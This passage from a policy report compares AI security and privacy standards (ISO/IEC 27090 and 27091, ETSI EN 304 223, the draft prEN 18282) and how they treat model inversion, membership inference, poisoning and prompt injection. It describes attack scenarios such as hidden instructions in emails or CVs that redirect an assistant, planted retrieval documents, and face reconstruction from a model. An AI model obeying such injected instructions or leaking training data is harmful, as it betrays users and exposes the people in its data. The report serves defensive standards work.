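A different SC 27 working group, on identity management and privacy technologies, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27091 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Work began in February 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and national bodies had until February 25, 2026 to vote on the draft. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) entered the formal approval stage on July 13, 2026. It is also a guidance document, intended to help organisations identify privacy risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, evaluate their consequences and treat them.

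IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025) describes the December 2025 draft. Clause 5 sets out a framework for analysing privacy risks, clause 6 covers the privacy of AI models, and clause 7 covers privacy engineering over the life cycle. An annex provides a template for describing use cases. IsecT says it only skimmed the draft, so this account is weaker evidence than its description of ISO/IEC 27090, and the committee may have changed the text since.

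Clause 6 covers membership inference, training data extraction, model inversion, poisoning and insider risk. IsecT describes the advice on controls as generic, giving limited access, anonymisation, pseudonymisation, and input and output filtering as examples. On that description, controls against model inversion, membership inference and extraction would again count as "recommended", though the same doubt about the verbs applies.

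Some of these controls do little against model inversion. Limiting access doesn't stop an attacker with a valid account. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, so a face recognition model might label someone "employee 417". An attacker could still reconstruct the face for that label, and anyone who knows the employee might recognise it. Output filters suit text better than faces. IsecT's examples don't include differential privacy, but the list isn't complete.

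IsecT also finds that the draft doesn't adequately address what happens when people withdraw consent after a company has trained a model on their data. The company can delete their records from the dataset, but the model may still reveal that those records were used in training. The company might have to retrain the model, which can be expensive, or find a way to remove the records' influence and show that this worked.

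### One leak, two standards

ISO/IEC (2023), an earlier technical report on assessing AI use cases, also treats security and privacy separately because the two kinds of analysis can differ. For example, a privacy analysis has to cover whether a company should have collected the data at all, even if nobody ever attacks the system.

The defences overlap much more than the analyses do. Three of Van der Veer's four groups of privacy controls for AI consist of security controls: those that protect personal data, those that minimise it and those that limit the effects of a model's behaviour. Only the fourth, which covers individual rights such as consent and correction, is specific to privacy.

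The table compares the attacks that IsecT mentions for each standard. A blank means only that the attack isn't among IsecT's examples.

| Attack | ISO/IEC 27090, published text | ISO/IEC 27091, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Membership inference | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Training data extraction | | Mentioned |
| Data poisoning | Mentioned | Mentioned |
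| Model extraction | Mentioned | |
| Prompt injection | Mentioned | |

Training data extraction could be hard to assign to one standard. A model trained on a company's source code may reproduce that code for a competitor, which is a security problem even if the code contains no personal data. If only the privacy standard covers extraction in any depth, the engineers who need the advice may never read it. Conversely, a prompt injection email that makes an assistant forward an employee's messages causes a privacy breach, but a privacy officer would have to look for the attack in the security standard. The privacy draft does refer readers to ISO/IEC 27090 for wider security matters.

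Model extraction can also make model inversion easier, because an attacker who steals a model's parameters gains white-box access. A security team might value a stolen model by what it cost to train, while a privacy team might assess inversion assuming that the attacker can only send queries. Each assessment could be sensible on its own, but together they would still miss the risk that a theft exposes the people in the training data.

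Even where both standards cover an attack, the two analyses can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the face recognition company thinks there is a 1% chance each year that someone will reconstruct the faces of 2,000 employees. It expects to lose €50,000 if that happens, and the best defence costs €5,000 a year. If the company counts only its own losses, the expected cost is 1% of €50,000, or €500 a year, and the defence isn't worth buying. If it also counts €500 of harm to each employee, the total cost of an incident rises to €1,050,000 and the expected cost to €10,500 a year, so the defence is worth more than twice its price.

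The figures are invented, and a loss of privacy is hard to price. But the security team and the privacy officer could each follow their own standard carefully and reach these different answers about the same model. Someone senior would then have to choose between the two answers. If the team and the officer never compare results, the company might go with whichever assessment it finished first.

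## ETSI EN 304 223 and its supporting documents

ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is 16 pages long and free to download. It mentions only a handful of attacks, while ISO/IEC 27090 describes about a dozen. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, however, it contains requirements, with a "shall" in 49 of its 72 provisions, so a company can fail to conform to it. It is hard to say whether a company that does conform has protected its model against inversion or prompt injection, because the standard deals with the two attacks in quite different ways.

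### From a British code to a European standard

The text began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on January 31, 2025. The government intended from the start to turn the code into a global standard through ETSI. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed this plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer government consultations aren't a cross-section of industry, but the principles evidently met little opposition among those who responded.

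In April 2025 ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the same title as the European standard. The approval process for the full standard began on September 8, 2025, and ETSI adopted it on December 8. National standards organisations voted on it, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, and ETSI (2026) announced the result on January 14. National bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

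The wording changed little between the UK Code and EN 304 223. The European standard still says it treats end-users as a separate group because "the voluntary Code" expects others to protect them, a phrase left over from the UK text. The Code's glossary defined both "model inversion" and "inference attack", in nearly the same words. The European standard kept only the first definition, so it recommends considering membership inference without explaining what that is. The UK government plans to update its Code to match the European text, according to Wired-Gov.

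Following EN 304 223 doesn't appear to give companies a legal presumption that they comply with any EU law. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation, although ETSI (2025) had compared its work plan with the AI Act in a gap analysis that May.

### Thirteen principles and five roles

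The standard divides its 13 principles among five phases in the life of an AI system.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions with a "shall" | Provisions with only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design (1–4) | Staff training, design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development (5–9) | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
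| Secure deployment (10) | Communication with users and other people affected | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance (11–12) | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life (13) | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

None of the "shall" provisions sets a numerical threshold, though some are still easy to check, such as whether a developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Developers and operators have to test a system before release, but four of the six provisions on testing are only recommendations, including those on using independent testers and looking for particular weaknesses. Three of the four provisions on monitoring are also recommendations, so an operator must keep logs but doesn't have to analyse them.

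Most principles apply mainly to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who deploy it. Some also apply to data custodians, who control the data. The other two roles are end-users and "affected entities", a label for people and technologies that don't necessarily interact with the system. One organisation can have several roles. The face recognition company in the earlier example would be a developer, an operator and probably a data custodian. Duties aren't always clearly divided between the roles. For example, one provision requires even end-users, who include ordinary consumers, to protect sensitive data such as training data.

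### Model inversion in the provisions

ETSI defines model inversion as a privacy attack that infers sensitive information about the training data by analysing a model's outputs. The definition is broader than the usual meaning in research because it also includes membership inference and training data extraction. But it doesn't clearly cover an attacker who analyses the parameters of a stolen model.

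Only Provision 5.1.3-1 mentions model inversion. Its first sentence requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage security risks. Its second recommends that their threat modelling, a structured search for ways to attack the system, address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The face recognition company could meet the requirement by analysing the risks of stolen passwords and server failures, and ignore the recommendation.

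Provision 5.2.5-4 is the closest to a test. It recommends that developers evaluate a model's outputs to make sure that operators and end-users can't use them to reverse engineer the training data. This fits the face recognition example, because the attacker there is a client. But the company can decline the recommendation. If it accepts, it still has to choose which attack to test against and how close a likeness counts as a failure. The choice of attack matters because Smith and colleagues found that a defence can look strong against the standard attack and fail against a better one.

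The strongest wording is in provision 5.2.2-2, on APIs, the interfaces through which other software sends queries to a model. A developer that offers an API to customers "shall" apply controls that mitigate attacks through it, and the provision gives a limit on the rate of queries as an example. Almost any limit would comply. A limit of 60 queries a minute would still let an attacker make 10,000 in less than three hours. The example also concerns attackers who want to reverse engineer or poison the model, and doesn't mention those who want to recover faces from its training data.

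Model inversion therefore counts as "recommended" on the coverage scale. It could arguably count as "required", because 5.2.2-2 covers attacks through an API and inversion can be carried out that way. But the scale includes only provisions that mention the attack, and a developer who had never heard of inversion could read 5.2.2-2 and think only of copying and overload.

ETSI EN 304 223 goes further on data poisoning. Provision 5.2.4-2 warns that public training data may be poisoned and requires developers to document where they got it. If someone later reports a poisoned web page, the developer may be able to use this record to find out whether the model was trained on it, although the record doesn't prevent poisoning.

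Provision 5.2.2-3 also requires developers to keep non-public training data inside their training and development environments. A model that has memorised private records carries them into the live service, which breaks the rule on a literal reading, though the drafters were probably thinking of files.

The standard does little for people whose faces might leak. A former employee whose photograph is still in the training data seems to be one of the "affected entities", but the standard defines these as people "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means indirectly affected. The only provision that mentions them recommends supporting them during and after a security incident.

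### Prompt injection in the provisions

EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection only once, in the introduction, as an example of how AI security differs from ordinary software security, and doesn't define it. Wired-Gov described the standard as tackling high-risk threats that include indirect prompt injection, but the standard covers it only through general provisions. The table applies these provisions to the earlier example of a stranger's email containing hidden instructions for an assistant that summarises an inbox.

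| Provision | Verb | What it asks for | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Shall | A system designed to withstand adversarial attacks | Depends on the meaning of "withstand" |
| 5.1.2-6 | Shall | Only the permissions that the system needs, after a risk assessment | Blocks actions that the assistant has no need to take |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Shall | Checks and sanitisation of data and inputs when designing the model | Might remove invisible text, but could miss instructions in ordinary words |
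| 5.1.3-2 | Shall | Warnings to operators and end-users about threats that developers can't resolve | The user knows to be careful with summaries |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Should | A check that outputs give operators and end-users no unintended influence | Little, because the attacker is neither an operator nor an end-user |

The standard defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Hidden instructions fit this definition well, so provision 5.1.2-2 obliges developers to deal with them. Model inversion fits badly, because the attacker's queries can all receive correct answers. The provision's verb "withstand" is hard to apply, since contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition beat all 13 models at least once. An auditor who took the word literally might have to fail every product built on a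 language model, but a loose reading could justify accepting almost any effort. ETSI almost certainly did not mean it literally, since it warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that AI systems remain riskier even after developers apply controls.

Provision 5.1.2-6 is the most likely to limit the damage. An assistant that only summarises emails has no need to delete them, so its developer has to withhold that permission. But an assistant sold for tidying inboxes does need to delete emails, and the provision allows this even while it is reading a stranger's email. The rule that David C cites is stricter, because it would reduce the assistant's privileges to the stranger's while it processed that email.

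The duty to warn in provision 5.1.3-2 matters more for prompt injection than for most software flaws. A developer can usually patch a flaw, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent injection. A developer who has identified the threat will therefore probably have to tell operators, who will have to tell users. A user who knows that summaries can be manipulated might check the mailbox before relying on one. The weakness of this duty is that a developer who never looked for the problem has nothing to report.

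Model inversion ranks above both forms of prompt injection on the coverage scale. Indirect prompt injection is only "named", and direct prompt injection is "absent", although a check for unintended influence by end-users would suit it well. Yet a developer who followed every "shall" and ignored every "should" would probably be better protected against indirect injection than against inversion. The developer would have restricted what the assistant can do, but might have done no more against inversion than set a generous query limit.

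### What the guide adds

ETSI promised a practical guide for small and medium-sized companies and others when it published TS 104 223. The guide, a technical report numbered TR 104 128 and titled *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in May. EN 304 223 lists it among documents that are not required for conformity. Its 74 pages illustrate the provisions with four hypothetical systems: a chatbot that uses another company's language model, a fraud detection model, a large language model platform and a small organisation's openly available legal model.

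The guide is much more specific than the standard about prompt injection. It warns that an attacker can coerce an AI system into taking actions. It suggests listing every connection the chatbot will have to other systems and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do through them. It also says developers should examine what would happen if the chatbot used those connections in the wrong order. In one example, the chatbot's developers identify indirect injection through uploaded PDFs as a threat and add it to their annual penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. In another, the operators of a hiring chatbot switch off its ability to send emails after an attacker uses prompt injection to abuse that function.

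Some of its advice is doubtful. In one example of how to set priorities, it rates indirect injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low risk for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. A company's internal files usually include text from outsiders, such as suppliers' contracts and forwarded emails. The flaws that Cato AI Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot could be exploited through this kind of material. A company that copied the low rating could leave a serious weakness until last.

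The guide covers model inversion in less detail, mostly in the fraud detection example. The developers include it in their threat model, and the data custodian considers it when deciding whether the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its data. For provision 5.2.5-4, on reverse engineering, the guide suggests that the system return broad risk categories instead of exact results. The stated purpose is to hide how the model makes decisions, but this should also hinder inversion, as coarse rounding did against the 2015 face attack.

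For the same system and provision, the guide describes an adversarial test that uses fabricated transactions designed to evade the fraud detector. This test does not assess whether an attacker could recover customers' records. The example for the language model platform is a better match, since its developers test whether responses disclose memorised training data, but the guide gives no threshold for that test. For query limits, it suggests "X requests per minute per user" and leaves the value of X to the reader.

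### Defences, platforms and the missing assessment method

The guide refers readers to two other ETSI reports. It suggests the *Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), TR 104 222, as material for training engineers, and cites TR 104 066, on the security testing of AI, under several of the testing provisions. EN 304 223 doesn't list either, so a developer who starts from the standard has to go through the guide to find ETSI's own material on defences and testing. Both are technical reports, so neither is binding.

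TS 104 033, a technical specification from June 2026, covers the computing platforms that run AI systems in data centres and elsewhere. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the specification deals with encrypting models and datasets, separating customers who share a processor, and recovering model training after a failure or attack. Encryption and separation make it harder to steal a model's parameters, which also makes model inversion harder.

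The platform should also detect "inference attacks". Here the phrase means attacks on a running model, including attempts to extract sensitive information, so it could cover model inversion as well as membership inference. Detection may be difficult, because the operator of a platform that hosts other companies' models may not know what normal use of each one looks like. It is unclear how binding these provisions are. Help Net Security's summary uses "must" for some features and "should" for others, but ETSI bans "must" in its documents, so the summary is probably paraphrasing.

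TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, could do the most to close the gap between requirements and tests. ETSI refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, and ETSI doesn't appear to have published it since. For now, each assessor has to decide what "withstand" means and which controls on an API are good enough.

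ETSI has solved this problem before, for a simpler kind of product. Its baseline standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet, EN 303 645, specifies outcomes and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes a companion specification, TS 103 701, that sets out how to assess a device against that standard. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says that the method makes test results comparable. But the device standard targets elementary weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords. A tester can check for those by trying a list of common passwords, whereas resistance to prompt injection depends on wordings that nobody has thought of yet.

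### The report on generative AI

Before ETSI published TR 104 159 in January 2026, IDM described it as a report that would apply the principles of EN 304 223 to generative AI, focusing on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Deepfakes and misinformation are harms from a system's output rather than attacks on the system.

ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) covers attacks on the system only briefly. About a page describes direct prompt injection, including jailbreaks and attempts to reveal the system prompt, and indirect injection through emails, documents and web pages. A single sentence on preventing indirect injection suggests data hygiene, evaluation before deployment, user training and technical guardrails. It omits restricted permissions, which EN 304 223 already requires. The report lists eight strategies against misinformation and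 six against hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Prompt injection counts as "described" because the report says only that developers "can" use the measures against it.

The report's section on data poisoning is largely about artists who alter their own images to protect them from companies that train on them without permission, so the person who tampers with the data may also be the injured party. Its section on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, concerns whether the model will generate harmful content. A model could pass such a test and still obey a hidden instruction to leave an email out of a summary. According to the section, testers adapt their attacks to each model, which makes results for different models hard to compare. This problem also applies to any test of prompt injection.

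On confidentiality, the report advises developers to anonymise models where this doesn't defeat their purpose, and to prevent models from disclosing personal data. It also lists differential privacy among its controls, but gives no value for ε. Its concluding table matches the controls to seven requirements for trustworthy AI rather than the 13 principles of EN 304 223, so a developer would have to work out which control helps to meet which provision.

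### Is a short baseline enough?

At 16 pages, the standard is short enough for a charity or a small software company to read. General requirements can also be quicker to agree on. The text went from British code to European standard in just over ten months, while ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. General wording should last longer as well. A requirement to withstand "adversarial attacks" covers prompt injection without revision, whereas one based on ENISA's 2023 examples would not have covered it.

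The Cline incident suggests how much general requirements could achieve, although the relevant provisions of EN 304 223 don't mention prompt injection. Provision 5.1.2-6 would probably have ruled out letting Cline's agent run commands, which it hardly needed to do to sort problem reports. The company took more than five weeks to act on a researcher's warning and then deleted the wrong credential. EN 304 223 requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities and a tested plan for handling incidents. A policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will respond to a report, but a company that had practised replacing its credentials might have noticed the mistake.

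A baseline standard can also become law. IDM reports that Australian rules based on EN 303 645 became mandatory for smart devices on March 4, 2026. Legislators might find it harder to adopt a long technical standard that needs frequent changes.

However, a company can conform without learning much about its own model. The face recognition company could train its staff, list its assets, limit each client to 60 queries a minute and test the service for evasion. It could claim to have met the relevant requirements without knowing whether a client could reconstruct an employee's face. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 also lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls. In the earlier calculation, the best defence cost the company more than it expected to lose from inversion. Even if the company knew about the risk, it could decide against the defence and still conform,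 although the expected harm to employees was much larger.

Customers could easily misread such a claim. The guide suggests that companies ask their suppliers for evidence that they follow TS 104 223, and the face recognition company could supply plenty. Its training records and asset list would be genuine, but the customer could not learn anything about leakage from them.

EN 304 223, as a short baseline, works better for prompt injection than for model inversion. It already requires restricted permissions, one of the most dependable defences against injection. For inversion, a developer has to attack its own model to find out whether a defence works, and the standard leaves this testing to the developer's discretion. Changing "should" to "shall" in provision 5.2.5-4 would require developers to look for the problem without lengthening the standard. They could still accept whatever they found,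 unless TS 104 216 or another document specified which attack to use and how much leakage is acceptable.

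## The draft European standard prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC intend their draft standard, prEN 18282, to give companies that follow it a legal presumption that they meet the cybersecurity requirement in the AI Act. ETSI's EN 304 223 appears to give no legal presumption of compliance with EU law. prEN 18282 has separate measures and a separate testing clause for a group of attacks that includes model inversion, and according to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for judging defences. If those criteria are specific enough, it could be the first standard to reach the "testable" level for inversion, though it seems to cover prompt injection in less detail.

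### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) of the Act contains the cybersecurity requirement, which applies only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have EU safety rules.

Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The Article doesn't set a minimum level of resilience.

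Model inversion doesn't alter a system or its outputs, so the Article covers it only as a "confidentiality attack", which the Act doesn't define. Prompt injection alters a system's outputs but isn't on the Article's list of attacks. The draft's scope repeats that list almost word for word, and its clauses on measures follow the same order, with generative AI added at the end. Generative AI may get so little space because the draft follows the list.

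### The timetable

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I.

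A harmonised standard gains its legal effect in stages. CEN and CENELEC draft and publish it at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. In its request for the AI standards, the Commission noted that the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a cited standard covers.

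The presumption has an extra benefit for providers of biometric systems, who can check conformity themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they normally need an outside body. For the other uses in Annex III, providers do their own checks whether or not they have applied the standards.

By early December 2026, one AI standard had gone through the whole process. EN 18286, on quality management, failed its first vote among national members and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version on July 12, and the Commission's citation took effect on October 14, as Digital Policy Alert records. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17,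 on quality management, so a company that follows it gains no such presumption under Article 15. CEN and CENELEC have also been considering ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC reports that they don't intend it for harmonisation under the Act, so it won't provide a presumption under Article 15 either.

CEN-CENELEC sent prEN 18282 out for enquiry on May 7, 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry. Germany's enquiry closed on July 15, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC doesn't appear to have announced the result.

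A positive vote could lead directly to publication. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that six of the most delayed drafts can skip the usual second vote. prEN 18282 is presumably one of them, since six of the seven main AI Act standards had not reached enquiry by early 2026.

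As of June 2026, prEN 18282 was planned for publication on January 12, 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. On the same schedule, prEN 18282 would provide a presumption of conformity from about April 2027, less than eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. A failed vote like the one on EN 18286 would leave providers even less time.

### From circumstances to measures

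The draft's clauses follow the order in which a provider would do the work. A recruitment company whose AI system screens CVs is a useful example, because Annex III lists employment and applicants have a motive to manipulate the result.

The company would start with the circumstances (clause 6), which include what the system is for, how it operates and which assets need protection. A binding annex lists assets specific to AI. This system reads files from strangers, and the company trained it partly on past applicants' records.

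The company next identifies vulnerabilities (clause 7) and threats (clause 8). One vulnerability is that the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, and the matching threat is an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. The company then decides which risks matter and which it can accept (clause 9), chooses measures (clause 10), tests them (clause 11) and documents the results (clause 12).

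The measures have the same five purposes as in Article 15(5). The draft defines "detect" as identifying an attack or attempted attack, and "control" as limiting or managing its consequences over time. The table illustrates the five purposes with measures that don't come from the draft. Its examples for model inversion assume that the face recognition company from the earlier example has begun selling its service to police, who use it to identify people in recorded video.

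| Purpose | Model inversion against the police system | Hidden instructions in a CV |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Return the best match without a confidence score | Remove invisible text before the model reads the CV |
| Detect | Flag accounts that send long series of slightly altered faces | Compare the text in the file with what a person sees on the page |
| Respond | Suspend the account | Send the application to a recruiter |
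| Resolve | Retrain the model with a tested defence | Correct the filter and reassess affected applicants |
| Control | Train a separate model for each police force, so that one attack exposes fewer people | Don't let the system reject or approve anyone by itself |

Prevention matters most for model inversion, because nobody can undo the disclosure once an attacker has reconstructed a face. Control may matter more for hidden instructions, because no known filter catches every wording, but a recruiter can still correct a bad recommendation. A standard that treated all five purposes as equally important for every attack could lead providers to spend money on less useful measures.

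A provider's choices will also depend on whose losses it counts. A note in the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". A provider that took this literally would count only its own losses. In the earlier calculation, doing so made a worthwhile defence against inversion look too expensive.

The draft reduces this problem by feeding its results into the provider's wider risk management. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for that, prEN 18228, which ETUC says covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A provider that applied both documents properly would count the harm to people in the training data, but a security team that worked only from the note might leave it out.

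### Confidentiality attacks

The draft defines "confidentiality attack", a term the Act leaves undefined. The definition includes attacks that extract, infer or reconstruct sensitive information about training data, model parameters or proprietary features such as system prompts. A note lists model inversion, membership inference and model extraction. The definition also seems to include training data extraction and system prompt disclosure, so it covers five of the twelve attacks in this report's comparison list.

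The draft also avoids a weakness in ETSI's definition of model inversion, which covers only analysis of a model's outputs. The draft's definition could include reconstructing faces from stolen parameters, although another note describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces".

Clause 10.4 contains measures against these attacks, sorted by the five purposes, and clause 11.6 covers testing. Model inversion therefore has a clearer place in the draft's structure than in that of EN 304 223.

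Grouping five attacks together makes individual attacks harder to look up. The draft defines model theft separately, but its roughly alphabetical list has no entry for model inversion where a reader would expect one. The cross-reference after "membership inference" leads to a definition of inference in general, as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. This is probably an editing mistake that the enquiry could correct.

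Because these definitions are missing, a provider could run only a membership inference test and assume that it also covered inversion, as could happen under ISO/IEC 27090. Clause 11.6 would have to require a separate test for each relevant attack to rule this out.

The test would also have to specify what the attacker knows. The draft has a subclause on "attacker knowledge assumptions", but it is in the clause on adversarial testing. The clause on confidentiality testing has no subclauses.

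### One page on generative AI

The table of contents gives a rough idea of how the committee divided its attention.

| Clause on measures | Approximate pages | Separate parts for the five purposes | Closest heading in the testing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 2 | Yes | Poisoning resistance |
| Model poisoning | 3 | Yes | Poisoning resistance |
| Evasion | 2 | Yes | Adversarial testing |
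| Confidentiality attacks | 3 | Yes | Confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | 1 | Yes | Model or algorithm exploitation |
| Generative AI, including language models | 1 | No | None of its own |

The first five clauses take up about eleven pages, while the clause on generative AI takes up about one. The clause on model flaws gets no more space, but it at least separates prevention from detection and the other purposes.

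The draft covers more attacks on generative models than page counts suggest, because some of them fall under other headings. System prompt disclosure is classed as a confidentiality attack. The definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, so unlike definitions limited to training data, it covers the planted documents in the PoisonedRAG attack. However, the draft's scope describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset. A provider could cite the scope to argue that tampering with its document collection isn't data poisoning.

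The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, whereas EN 304 223 defines neither. The draft is less clear about what a provider has to do to address them. Its definition of model evasion, altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, is broad enough to include prompt injection. But it defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which suits a photograph with altered pixels much better than a CV with a hidden paragraph of instructions.

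A recruitment company could therefore misspell a few words in its test CVs, check that the scores barely change and call this adversarial testing. The subclause on choosing relevant attacks or the one on red-team testing might prevent this narrow reading by requiring testers to try hidden instructions too.

### The acceptance criteria

Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", could determine whether the draft sets a real test for any of these attacks. The public can read the contents, introduction, scope and definitions for free, but must buy the draft to read the rest, which costs at least €149.80 in Germany. Without the full text, nobody outside the process can tell which provisions use "shall", whether clause 10.4 requires particular defences or what result counts as a failure.

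Clauses 11.7, 11.8, 11.9 and 12 all begin on page 39, so the acceptance criteria fill less than a page and perhaps only a few lines. The same text has to cover an exam-marking system, a border control scanner and a medical device, so it seems unlikely to set a separate limit on leakage for each. It seems more plausible that providers must set their own criteria before testing, as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires for robustness.

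Length is weak evidence, though, because a limit can be stated in one sentence. The criteria promised in the scope might also be elsewhere, perhaps in clause 5.3 on "required outcomes" or among the measures for each attack. They can't be in another standard that the draft makes compulsory, because the draft has no normative references. ISO/IEC 27090, for example, supplies definitions but no binding test method.

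Model inversion rates at least "named" on the coverage scale. It probably rates "required", because the draft describes its contents as requirements and has clauses on measures and tests for confidentiality attacks. Whether it rates "testable" depends on clauses that only buyers of the draft can read.

The secrecy around drafting has attracted criticism. On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for AI standards to be developed more openly, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission has also proposed free access to standards developed under EU law. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal, so it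 may take effect too late for providers preparing for December 2027.

### What the scope leaves out

Most of the systems in the earlier examples are probably not high-risk. Annex III doesn't list summarising an inbox as a use. The face recognition company's original product might also be exempt, because the Act excludes systems that only confirm someone's identity for access to a building. But the product compares each face with every name, so the company would need legal advice on whether the exclusion applies. A provider of a system that isn't high-risk can follow prEN 18282 voluntarily, but Article 15(5) wouldn't oblige it to defend against model inversion.

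The amending law could narrow the scope further. For some AI safety components in Annex I products, the Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where the rules for the product's sector protect people at least as well. Mondaq reports that the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by August 2, 2027.

The draft also covers only the security risks specific to AI and leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. This avoids repeating ISO/IEC 27001, but a single attack can involve both kinds of risk. When the provider decides how much access to assume in its inversion tests, it would need to consider that an attacker could steal the model's parameters by conventional means.

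One of the draft's principles allows alternatives where particular techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify them in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because a rule without exceptions could keep useful systems off the market. Nobody has a reliable way to make a language model ignore every hidden instruction, and enough differential privacy to stop inversion might make a medical model unsafe.

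But the provider first decides what is attainable. The face recognition company might call retraining too expensive and offer a generous query limit instead. An authority could see that decision by asking for the documentation, but it would need its own test results to know whether the substitute worked. Authorities could police the exception more easily if the provider had to test the substitute against the same attack and meet the same limit.

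### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, isn't by itself a high-risk system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that when a company builds a product on another company's model, the model and the product are regulated separately. The model's developer has duties under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the company that builds a high-risk product has the duties that prEN 18282 supports.

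ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The later postponement didn't affect them. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

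Developers who sign that chapter commit to protecting these models from theft and unauthorised access, and to making their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Much of the rest concerns management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The chapter addresses large-scale harm, so a developer could follow it closely without measuring whether the model reveals one patient's record.

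This division creates a practical problem for the recruitment company. It can test whether its product leaks the applicant records it used to adapt the model, but it can't run LiRA on the original training data, because the attack requires training reference models on data the company doesn't have. It also can't remove repeated passages from that data or retrain the model from scratch. The model's developer could do all of this, but prEN 18282 sets no requirements for that developer unless it also provides a high-risk system.

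Prompt injection is easier for the recruitment company to manage. The company controls which files the model reads and what the rest of the software allows the model to do, even though it may not be able to change how the model responds to hidden instructions.

### Agents

Neither the Act nor the draft standards treat agents as a separate legal category, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The legal duties that apply to an agent, as to any other AI system, depend on what it does. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes code usually isn't. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under draft Commission guidelines, authorities would assess linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would stop a company from avoiding the rules by splitting a task among several agents.

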